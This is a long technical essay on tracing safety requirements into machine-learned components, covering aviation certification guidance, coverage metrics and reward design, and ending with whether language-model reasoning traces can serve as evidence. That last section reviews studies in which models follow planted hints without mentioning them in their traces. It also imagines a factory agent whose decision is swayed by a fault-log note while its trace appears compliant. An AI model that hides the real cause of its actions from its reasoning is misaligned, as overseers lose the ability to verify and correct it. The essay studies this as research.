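Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that training data is an abstract form of low-level requirements because it captures the requirements that the trained system should satisfy. They use DO-178C's checks on low-level requirements to derive nine areas in which developers need confidence in the data. For example, the data should relate to the intent of the high-level requirement and be unbiased, sufficient and self-consistent. They illustrate consistency with a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed. A very smooth landing in wet conditions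 could produce nearly the same sensor readings as flight, so the data would contain similar readings with contradictory labels.

A written requirement is a general rule that covers cases nobody has photographed, while data consists of examples. The toy network's four training images are equally consistent with the rule "switch the valve off if an object fills more than a fifth of the opening" and the rule the network learned. The two rules give different results for the black glove, and the images give no basis for choosing between them.

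Taken literally, the claim would also make it impossible to criticise the data. If the images were the requirement, a network that missed black gloves would comply with it. Banks and Ashmore avoid this by keeping a written high-level requirement and checking the data against it. Their claim is a convincing reason to review training data as carefully as requirements, since the data shapes so much of the behaviour, but it is much less convincing if it means that the data can replace a rule.

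### One test that covers everything

Structural coverage, the usual second safeguard, works badly here. In the toy network, a single test with the bare hand runs every line of the program and so achieves full statement coverage. The same test also gives both neurons a value above zero.

A stricter coverage measure doesn't help much. Suppose each max(0, …) counts as a decision that the tests must take both ways. Tests with the bare hand, the bare forearm and the dark empty opening then give complete coverage, because between them they switch each neuron on and off and produce both valve outputs. All three tests pass, but the network still misses the black glove.

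The same thing happens in real networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten random inputs through each of its test networks and got 100% code coverage every time. The same inputs activated at most 34% of the neurons, and as few as 0.3% in one image-recognition network. The paper therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold during testing.

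Neuron coverage can also be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only with further inputs. Results vary so widely partly because they depend on the network and the activation threshold.

Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neural networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version in which the tests must show that each neuron in one layer can independently affect each neuron in the next. This resembles the original but loses most of its diagnostic value. The coverage gap in the press controller pointed to the service mode, but a gap between two neurons would not point to anything an engineer could question.

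In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. The measures were better at detecting whether a test set was varied, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations on one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 on another. Neuron coverage may help engineers notice that their test images are too similar, but it is a poor guide to whether the tests would find a fault.

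### The search for unintended behaviour

Engineers found the service mode because it was a separate piece of code that traced to no requirement. The toy network's failure with black gloves has no separate code, because the same few numbers produce the right answer for the bare hand and the wrong answer for the glove. Engineers therefore have no orphan code to trace and no unexecuted line to investigate.

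*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that developers cannot use traceability to show that a machine-learned implementation is complete, and that learning may introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent. Cofer (2023) adds that structural coverage can no longer reveal missing requirements or insufficient data, so with the camera network, someone has to think of black gloves before they can check whether that case is missing.

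Engineers therefore examine the inputs instead of the program. They can test many more kinds of image, and they can make the system reject images unlike those it was trained for. Valot and colleagues take the second approach with a derived requirement that the system mark its weight estimate as invalid if the flight parameters fall outside the stated operating conditions. In the toy network, a simple range check on each input would catch the black glove, because its brightness of 0.1 is below anything in the training images. But the check would not catch a grey glove with *s* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.35, which the network also misses (*y* = 0.25), because each value is within its range and only the combination is unfamiliar.

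### When a reward replaces the labels

In supervised learning, a person can at least check that an image labelled "hand" shows a hand. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. The agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward, a number the designers hope represents what they want.

Suppose a company trains an agent to control the speed of the ram. The agent earns 1 point for each finished part and loses 1,000 points each time the ram takes longer than 150 ms to stop. Running the ram faster produces two extra parts a minute but causes one late stop every ten hours. Over those ten hours, the faster setting gains 1,200 points and loses 1,000, so training favours it. SYS-4 is an absolute limit, but this reward favours breaking it whenever the extra parts earn more points than the late stops lose.

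A penalty of 2,000 points would reverse the result in this case. But the right penalty depends on how much production the agent can gain, and the agent receives no penalty for a late stop that the simulator fails to record. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the safety limit separate from the reward, which is closer to how engineers write requirements. However, the usual methods limit an average over many runs, so individual runs can still include late stops.

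Aravantinos and Diehl exclude reinforcement learning from their mapping, and it would be hard to add. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training data, because the agent's actions determine which situations it meets. A developer would have to trace requirements to the simulator and the reward function instead. Test failures are also harder to attribute, since a late stop may result from a speed the agent chose a second earlier.

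Some agents keep learning after deployment, so their test results soon apply only to a version that no longer exists. Dmitriev and colleagues exclude such systems from their analysis. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration will also begin with models that do not change after deployment.

### When a language model acts

Suppose instead that a factory lets a language-model agent restart the press after a stop. The agent can call software tools that fetch the camera image, read the fault log and start the ram. Under the relevant requirement, SYS-5, the ram shall not restart by itself when the operator withdraws their hand.

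The supplier trained the model on general text long before anyone at the factory wrote SYS-5. The training data therefore has no particular relation to the requirement, and that relation is the first thing Banks and Ashmore would check. The factory probably can't see the data either, so it could not fill in the middle of Aravantinos and Diehl's mapping.

The engineers can put SYS-5 word for word into the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. The link from SYS-5 to the prompt shows that they gave the model the requirement, but nothing further down the chain shows how the model turns it into a decision about the ram.

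Output can also vary from run to run, because language models usually pick each next word partly at random. Zietsman notes that engineers then cannot use repeated tests in the standard way to verify that behaviour is unambiguous. If the agent wrongly restarts the press once in 1,000 runs with identical inputs, a test of 20 runs would pass 98% of the time. Engineers would need about 3,000 runs without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and those runs would cover only one situation. They can switch off the random choice, but a slight change in the wording of the fault log could still change the decision.

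The tools can change as well. If the maker of the fault log rewords its messages, the agent may start to act differently even though nobody has changed the model or the prompt. Engineers would specify the format of each message for conventional software and test against it, but any text that a tool returns can influence what a language model does next.

Finally, a supplier that hosts the model can update it. The factory's test results then apply to an old version, and an assessor would no longer accept them as they stand. The factory can largely avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers and keeping the weights under configuration control, but this would not solve the problem of tracing SYS-5 into the weights.

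### The 2021 Statement of Concerns

The aviation industry recognised many of these problems early. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI, which published a *Statement of Concerns* in 2021 as AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes the statement as a review of whether current software, hardware and system standards are compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) calls it a gap analysis and a first step towards a means of compliance, a method regulators would accept for showing that a system meets their rules.

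Bezzecchi and colleagues list six main concerns from the statement. Most still stand, at least in part:

| Concern in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing assurance methods do not suit systems that developers specify through data | Partly addressed: the committee has drafted a method for supervised models up to Level C |
| Data-driven development does not fit the usual requirements, traceability and explicit design | Stands for everything below the model's own requirements |
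| The training data may be insufficient | Partly addressed: engineers can state their statistical confidence, but only for conditions they have sampled |
| Unintended behaviour is harder to predict and detect | Stands |
| Designers and users may be unable to explain the system's behaviour | Stands for large networks |
| Statistical performance creates uncertainty for the conventional systems around the model | Partly addressed: engineers can show that the deployed model matches the trained one, but must still justify its error rate |

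In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft standard, the committee repeated that the low-level design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs. The draft addresses this with learning assurance, planned evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still describes a mismatch between data-driven development and DO-178C, and cites a review that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

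Progress has also been slower than the committee hoped. In 2021, Gabreau and colleagues showed a schedule that planned a standard in 2022 for models trained before deployment and another in 2024 for other kinds of AI. By August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish the first standard in June 2026 and had left reinforcement learning to a later issue. The first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, so it would not cover the ram-speed agent and probably not the language-model agent.

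## Can records of data and operating conditions replace the missing links?

Engineers cannot link a requirement to the weights that fulfil it, but they can record the conditions the network is meant for, the data they trained it on and its test results. Learning assurance turns these records into evidence for certification. Issue 2 of the *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which the European aviation regulator EASA published in 2024, is the most detailed public account of learning assurance. The paper is early guidance and is not law. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (in which the training data has no labels), and only for models that developers freeze before approval.

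EASA wants developers to correct errors in the learning process until they can show, with adequate confidence, that the learned part meets its requirements, generalises (performs well on new data) and is robust (keeps working in adverse conditions). A developer can attempt this without knowing what any particular weight is for.

### The W-shaped process

EASA keeps the ordinary V for the system as a whole but extends it to a W for the learned part, with one half for learning and one for implementation. In the learning half, engineers write requirements, collect and label data, choose a type of model, train it and test the result. In the implementation half, they turn the trained model into a program for the product's computer, check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour, and test the program in the wider system. The bit-for-bit comparison in the helicopter project is an example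 of the conversion check. Finally, the engineers review the verification and confirm that the data covered the intended conditions.

Engineers usually go through the learning half several times. If the camera network misses too many gloved hands, they add images and retrain it. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test data. Once engineers have adjusted a network in response to a test set, a good score on that set proves little, and they may need a new test set.

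### From the factory floor to the images

Objective DA-02 in the Concept Paper calls for written requirements on the learned part. They must cover safety, security, function, interfaces and operation, including the detection of inputs unlike the training data. For the press, ML-1 would be one of several such requirements.

Objective DA-03 comes closer to a conventional trace link. The developer describes the conditions in which the whole system must work, called the operating domain, and the conditions in which the learned part must work, called the operational design domain (ODD). The developer then links each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the operating domain, if it has one. The descriptions differ because the network receives pixels. Factory lighting corresponds to brightness in the image, but blur from a vibrating camera has no counterpart in the operating domain.

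Under objective DA-04, the developer writes requirements on the data. These deal with its relevance, accuracy, labelling, origin and protection from corruption, and with whether it covers the ODD. For gloves on the press, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Content | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | OD-2: Operators wear company gloves, from white to black | SYS-4 |
| ODD | ODD-5: Glove brightness from 0 to 1 | OD-2 |
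| Data requirement | DQ-9: Each data set shall contain at least 500 hands in each tenth of that range | ODD-5 |
| Data | Image 18,204: black glove, camera 3, label checked by two people | DQ-9 and the original recording |
| Test result | The network misses 12 of the 500 hands in the darkest tenth | ML-1 and DQ-9 |

Twelve misses in 500 is 2.4%, far above the 0.01% that ML-1 allows. By following these links, the engineers would therefore find the problem with black gloves before the press reached a customer. But they could do so only because someone had thought of glove colour and written OD-2.

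*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, gives a hypothetical example of a similar chain. A network has to find the receiving aircraft in camera images during aerial refuelling. The system must work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this requirement into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. They require each condition to make up 25% of most of the data sets, and classify images by their average brightness.

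A trace matrix would show all the links in this example as complete, but each one involves a lot of judgement. The refinement excludes night, which the original requirement did not. Average brightness may be a poor guide to the weather, since under another requirement the tanker must also fly over both sea and desert, and a cloudy desert could look as bright as a sunny sea. Unless the four conditions are equally common in service, giving them equal shares of the test data will produce a misleading average error rate.

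### Derived requirements and the origin of data

The data work also produces derived requirements. If the engineers find that the network is unreliable when image brightness is below 0.1, and narrow the ODD to exclude such images, somebody has to decide what the press should do when a lamp fails. Under objectives DA-08 and DA-09, the developer must pass derived requirements to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, validate the requirements and determine their effects. This is the same safeguard that DO-178C applies to ordinary software, and it seems to carry over well.

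EASA also wants developers to be able to trace every data set back to its source and reproduce each step in between. If a camera had a faulty lens, developers could find and remove every image it took, then retrain the network. But they can't tell from these records what the network learned from those images.

If the data comes from outside the company, the developer may also start the chain at a later stage and explain how the supplier managed the earlier ones. For a ready-made model, the developer prepares only a test set and may rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the evidence about training. These concessions are practical, but they leave the assessor with less to check.

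### Generalisation and robustness

EASA requires three separate data sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the network, and the test set to measure the final result. For safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. For the press, this should mean that each person's hands appear in only one set, because successive images of one hand are not independent.

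The developer must also provide a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in service. One of EASA's examples is:

*G* < √((*d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*)

*G* is the gap, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way.

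With 40,000 images, a very simple model with *d* = 10 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of at most 4.8 percentage points. With *d* = 10,000, which is still modest for a neural network, the bound rises to 72 percentage points, too loose to be useful. ML-1 allows only 0.01 percentage points of error in total. Even the very simple model would need more than 22 billion images to bring the bound that low.

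EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. It therefore also allows bounds from testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity. The press engineers' test of about 30,000 independent images is of this kind and is much more useful than the formula. However, its result applies only if the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images.

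Other objectives require engineers to examine how training results change when they replace some images, add labelling errors or start from different random weights. This addresses the worry that another random seed might produce a different answer for the black glove. Engineers must also test the trained network with small disturbances throughout the ODD, rare and extreme cases, inputs from outside the ODD, and inputs designed to fool it. Formal methods could help to find such inputs, although EASA notes that these methods can currently examine only small regions around particular inputs.

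### How many cells does an ODD have?

At the end of the process, the developer must show that the test data covers the whole ODD. EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bands, so that the ODD becomes a grid of cells, and counting the data points in each cell.

The toy network for the press has two inputs, *s* (share of the opening filled) and *b* (brightness). Dividing each into ten bands gives 100 cells, and each of the four training images falls in a different one. The cells for the black glove (*s* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1) and the grey glove (*s* = 0.4, *b* = 0.35) are both empty, so the grid reveals both gaps, whereas the simple range check did not detect the grey glove. Nobody had to anticipate gloves to find these gaps, because brightness was already a parameter.

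Suppose the engineers fill the grey glove's cell with a test image of a hand at *s* = 0.48 and *b* = 0.38. The network's output is 0.48 + 0.38 − 0.5 = 0.36, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the valve switches off and the test passes. The engineers mark the cell as covered. But the network still misses the grey glove, which lies in the same cell, because its output for the glove is only 0.25.

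Smaller cells would help, but there are soon too many of them. The next table divides every parameter into ten bands and assumes that 40,000 images fall into the cells uniformly at random.

| Parameters | Cells | Average images per cell | Cells with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: share filled, brightness | 100 | 400 | none |
| 3: plus glove shade | 1,000 | 40 | none |
| 4: plus hand angle | 10,000 | 4 | about 180 (2%) |
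| 5: plus blur | 100,000 | 0.4 | about 67,000 (67%) |
| 6: plus shine of the metal | 1,000,000 | 0.04 | about 961,000 (96%) |

A few images per cell are not enough to support a claim about the error rate there. If the network gets all four hand images in a cell right, the engineers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 53% of such hands. To show that it meets ML-1 in every cell of the four-parameter grid, they would need about 30,000 images in each, or 300 million altogether.

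For performance, EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs. If each parameter is divided into ten bands, developers have 1,500 combinations to check, instead of a million for all six parameters together. That number is manageable, but checking pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a dark glove in a blurred image of shiny metal.

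In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the entire grid of inputs to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude between the aircraft (100 bands), each aircraft's vertical speed (32 bands each), the time to their closest approach (60 bands) and the previous advice (9 values). Together these make 55,296,000 cells.

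The engineers reduced this number in two steps. First, they merged the values for previous advice into one and fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed, because it flew level in their scenarios, which left 192,000 cells. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically or were too far apart to collide in the time remaining. For example, aircraft closing at 3,200 feet per minute cover about 530 feet in ten seconds, so with a 100-foot safety margin, separations above about 630 feet hardly matter. This left 76,416 cells.

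The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows, about ten for each of the 192,000 cells, but covered only 6,455 cells, or 3.36%. In the final grid, it covered 2,001 cells, or 2.62%. These low figures show how badly a large data set can cluster. They are not a criticism of VerticalCAS, because the scenarios were not designed for coverage. The method also lists the missing cells, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

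The restriction to relevant altitudes follows from physics and is convincing. But most of the reduction came from the first step, so the final grid provides no evidence about an intruder that is climbing or descending. Stefani and colleagues stress that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, since a cell counts as covered even if the network gives the wrong advice there.

### Trying out the objectives

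*On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* applied EASA's guidance to a relatively simple task, training a network to reproduce the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. This should be a favourable case, because the reference model gives the right answer for any place and date it covers, so nobody has to label data. The study still found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees, and it recommends caution about the guidance. The press engineers would probably have a harder time, since they have no formula for determining whether an image contains a hand.

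Tracing the operating domain to the ODD seems more achievable. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this for pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system with one network for vertical advice and another for horizontal. They described how pilots would use the system, listed its operating conditions, assigned functions to each component and derived an ODD for each network.

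For example, the operating domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The vertical network needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes, so the engineers replaced absolute altitude with relative altitude. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network covers the last 60 seconds before they lose safe separation. The aircraft can close a gap of up to 10,000 feet in that time, so the ODD limits relative altitude to 10,000 feet. An assessor can check this link with simple arithmetic.

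Werner and colleagues assessed their own method against a subset of EASA's requirements and judged that it fully met 72.2% of them and partly met the rest. Their ODD for the horizontal network has 16 attributes, while an earlier ODD for the same use from MLEAP, a European research project, has six. The additions include aircraft type, without which helicopters could end up in the data unnoticed.

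Other entries are less reassuring. The ODD sets both pilot reaction time and GPS error to zero. These assumptions are clearly recorded, so a reviewer can challenge them, but advice that works only if the pilot reacts instantly would be of little use in a cockpit. The column for how often each value occurs is mostly blank, because the engineers can fill it in only after they collect the data. Statistical claims about performance depend on these frequencies.

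### Reinforcement learning and language models

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and systems that operate with remote human supervision or none (EASA, 2026). EASA's formal rule proposal is narrower. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves the rest for later.

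*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm (2026)*, a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that large language models are now in scope and that developers may be able to use ready-made ones, under strict limits on how critical the application is. It also reports that EASA treats the operating domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who cannot show which rule produced an output can instead show that the output occurred within the declared conditions.

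Records of data and operating conditions are a reasonable substitute for the missing links when the component is a camera, because engineers can describe its conditions with quantities such as brightness and blur. They work less well for the language-model agent that restarts the press. The agent reads a fault log, and nobody knows which features of a sentence should be the parameters that describe its operating conditions. Two nearly identical messages can lead to different decisions.

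Under Issue 2, a developer who uses a ready-made model must already analyse and deactivate the functions that the product does not use. This rule would be awkward to apply to a language model. An engineer can remove an unused output from an image classifier, but cannot switch off a language model's ability to write poetry in the same way, because that ability is not a separate component.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for what to link in reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS, a six-stage method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. In AMLAS, developers derive the model's safety requirements from the system's, then use them to derive data requirements. A separate team verifies the model, and each stage ends with an argument supported by evidence.

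A reinforcement-learning agent has no fixed data set, so the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, uses three plans instead. The training plan describes the simulator and how the agent will explore. The developers use the internal test plan, while an independent team uses the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The developers also record the reward function in a log.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

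| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, random positions | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Independent test, random positions | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Independent test, starting near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the independent team started it close to the obstacle, where it failed two of the three requirements. This is a good reason to have a separate team with its own plan. However, the passes are weaker evidence than they appear. With 500 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is about four percentage points, so 60.8% does not establish that the true rate is above 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the table gives only averages, so many missions could have exceeded it.

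Two formulas in the write-up also appear to be wrong. The formula for checking the 60% requirement refers to the state that an earlier formula defines as a collision, and the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The results suggest that the team ran the correct versions. Even so, a trace matrix would show the requirement, the formula and the test as properly linked, and only a person who read the formulas would notice the errors.

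### What the other frameworks link

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, resembles EASA's approach. It leads from vehicle safety requirements to safety requirements on the AI system and then to requirements on the data sets. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, by contrast, developers of Class II software choose the properties they need, such as robustness, and then look for methods to achieve them.

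| Framework | Status in December 2026 | What the developer links |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, with Issue 03 proposed | Operating domain to ODD, data requirements, data sets and test results |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Vehicle safety requirements to AI safety requirements, data-set requirements and an assurance argument |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, no binding requirements | Desired properties to methods for achieving them |
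| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Intended to turn the approach of TR 5469 into requirements |
| AMLAS | Guidance, published in 2021 | System safety requirements to model requirements, data, tests and arguments |
| AMLAS-RL | Research proposal, published in 2025 | As AMLAS, but with training and test plans in place of data sets |

The frameworks differ in where their links start and how binding they are, but none requires or recommends linking a requirement to a particular part of the trained model.

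### Can developers bound the uncertainty instead?

The main objection is that these records trace the process and the conditions but not the behaviour. Two networks trained with different random seeds could have identical trace links and still respond differently to the grey glove, so the evidence that either is safe has to come from the tests.

EASA does not claim otherwise. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims for uncertainty that developers can bound and manage. In Issue 2, EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and asks them to address the remaining risk. Testing cannot cover every behaviour of ordinary software either, so incomplete testing is not in itself a reason to reject a neural network.

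However, a bound holds only for a particular mix of conditions. Suppose the test set has 30,000 images of hands, 300 of which show black gloves, and the network detects every hand. The engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one hand in 10,000 overall, but only that it misses fewer than about one in 100 in black gloves. If a factory then gives everyone black gloves, the press is still inside its ODD, but the test supports a bound 100 times weaker than the overall one.

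The engineers could fix this by collecting 30,000 images of black gloves. They could do the same for ten glove shades, but not for 10,000 combinations of conditions, so somebody has to decide which conditions need their own bound. They would not face this choice with check_curtain, because an engineer can read the function, see that glove colour is not an input and rule it out.

A bound on errors per image also does not bound accidents. If an operator reaches into the press 400 times a shift and the network misses one image in 10,000, it will miss the first image of a hand about once every 25 shifts. This would rarely matter if misses were independent, because the next image comes 10 ms later and would almost certainly reveal the hand. But a black glove looks much the same 10 ms later, so the network may miss it repeatedly while the ram comes down. The engineers therefore need to test whole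 hand movements, with enough different hands and gloves to bound the chance of a long run of misses.

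## Can an agent's reasoning trace count as evidence?

Operating conditions are a poor way to describe the language-model agent that restarts the press. But unlike the camera network, the agent writes out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before it acts. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Engineers can compare it with a requirement, so it is a natural candidate for the missing traceability link.

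### A trace from the press

From SYS-5, which forbids the ram to restart by itself, engineers might derive three requirements for the agent:

- AG-1: The agent shall restart the ram only after the operator has pressed the "ready" button.
- AG-2: The agent shall restart the ram only if a later camera image shows an empty opening.
- AG-3: The agent shall not restart the ram while the log shows a fault that could delay the valve.

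An invented trace for one restart might look like this:

| Line | What the agent writes | Requirement it seems to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The press stopped at 14:03 because the controller detected a hand. | none |
| 2 | The operator pressed "ready" at 14:05. | AG-1 |
| 3 | The image from 14:06 shows nothing in the opening. | AG-2 |
| 4 | The log has one entry, low oil pressure, which does not affect the valve. | AG-3 |
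| 5 | The operator asked for the restart, so the ram is not restarting by itself. | SYS-5 |
| 6 | Start the ram. | none (the action) |

An assessor could start from AG-2 and find line 3, or start from line 4 and ask which requirement it serves, but could do neither with a file of weights.

Line 4 is the best argument for reading traces. In it, the agent makes a design assumption that no engineer wrote down, that low oil pressure is harmless. In a hydraulic press, low oil pressure could slow the valve and push the stopping time past the 150 ms in SYS-4. An engineer who reads the trace can object to the assumption before anyone gets hurt.

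Many researchers already treat reasoning traces as evidence. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against the practice, found that 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems that used chain of thought treated it as a way to make the model interpretable.

Safety engineers have also debated whether a trace shows how a model reached its answer. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2026) preferred models that show their traces when solving maths problems, because he could see how they had interpreted his question and what they had simplified. Sherwood (2026) asked whether he was confident that the trace matched the path the model had followed, and linked to a study by Anthropic. Jones replied that he had not paid particular attention to this, but had once seen a trace contain "1+1=1" while the model continued as if the answer were 2. He compared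 a trace to an argument on a whiteboard, which jumps around, and thought the model might have switched branches without reporting it. He dismissed the Anthropic study, arguing that the researchers' jobs depend on believing that language models are more than sophisticated token predictors.

If a model can switch branches without reporting it, an assessor cannot tell which lines of the trace led to the action, even though Jones may well be right about the whiteboard. The motives of Anthropic's researchers also matter less now that other groups have run similar experiments.

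A reasoning trace could replace the link from LL-31 to check_curtain only if it had four properties that the link already has. It would have to give the real cause of the action, apply to every run, stay the same when engineers repeat a run, and allow someone independent of the agent to check it.

### Does the trace give the real cause?

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. The study planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, a visual mark on one option and an answer key in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned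 it.

On the press, the equivalent of a hint would be a note in the fault log such as "Order late, keep the press moving". If the agent restarts the ram when the log contains this note and waits when it doesn't, the note changed its decision. But the agent could still write the same six lines, which would appear to address every requirement.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints presented as their own earlier answer. Model size was a weaker predictor than model family and training method, so a factory could not assume that a bigger model would give a more faithful trace.

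Which text the factory keeps also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers they show users. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, an acknowledgement of the hint appeared only in the reasoning. In 11.8%, neither text contained one. A factory that stored only the agent's final explanation would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements.

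Anthropic has since written in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that hint tests no longer work because recent models rarely follow the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on 30 models, disputes this, finding that every model still followed some incorrect hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them. Models were also more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, which is mildly reassuring because wrong hints are more dangerous.

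The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. The replication did not reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek-R1. When an older model judged the traces, the faithfulness score was close to the original, but a newer judge scored the same traces much higher. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Using any of these numbers in a safety case would be unwise, but in all the studies, models sometimes failed to mention something that changed their answer.

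*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests may detect incomplete explanations rather than unfaithful ones. A model performs a huge number of operations in parallel, so an account of a few sentences must leave most of them out. This is a fair defence of traces as explanations, but it helps less with traceability. An incomplete trace might support the claim that the agent considered the camera image. SYS-5 also requires that nothing else, such as a late order, can start the ram, and an incomplete trace cannot show this.

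### What if the agent cannot act without it?

The strongest argument for treating traces as evidence is that a model sometimes needs them to complete a task. If a task is too hard to do in one step, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so a reader can see at least part of the real computation. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025 and tested it on Gemini models.

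In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the test on 11 models from six families. They gave each model questions it could usually answer correctly and added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated that answer, while complex hints required the model to work it out, for example by doing arithmetic. They counted how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models.

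This supports the defence, although the experiment cannot distinguish a model that cannot decode a hint from one that is less inclined to act on it after reasoning in writing. Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much writing helps by comparing each model's accuracy with a trace to its accuracy when it must answer immediately. On multiplication of large numbers, writing was essential for most models, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. They conclude that any safety case based on reading traces has to establish how much writing helps each model.

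Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested more directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took correct traces from a small model, Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model relied on the written steps, the error should have carried through to the answer.

| Task | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the corrupted step | Corrected it openly | Reached a wrong answer |
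|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The middle two columns depend heavily on how the judge distinguishes ignoring an error from correcting it, but the last column does not. On easy tasks, the written steps hardly affected the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result within single traces. Models often settled on an answer well before they stopped writing, and cutting traces by up to 55% caused almost no loss of performance.

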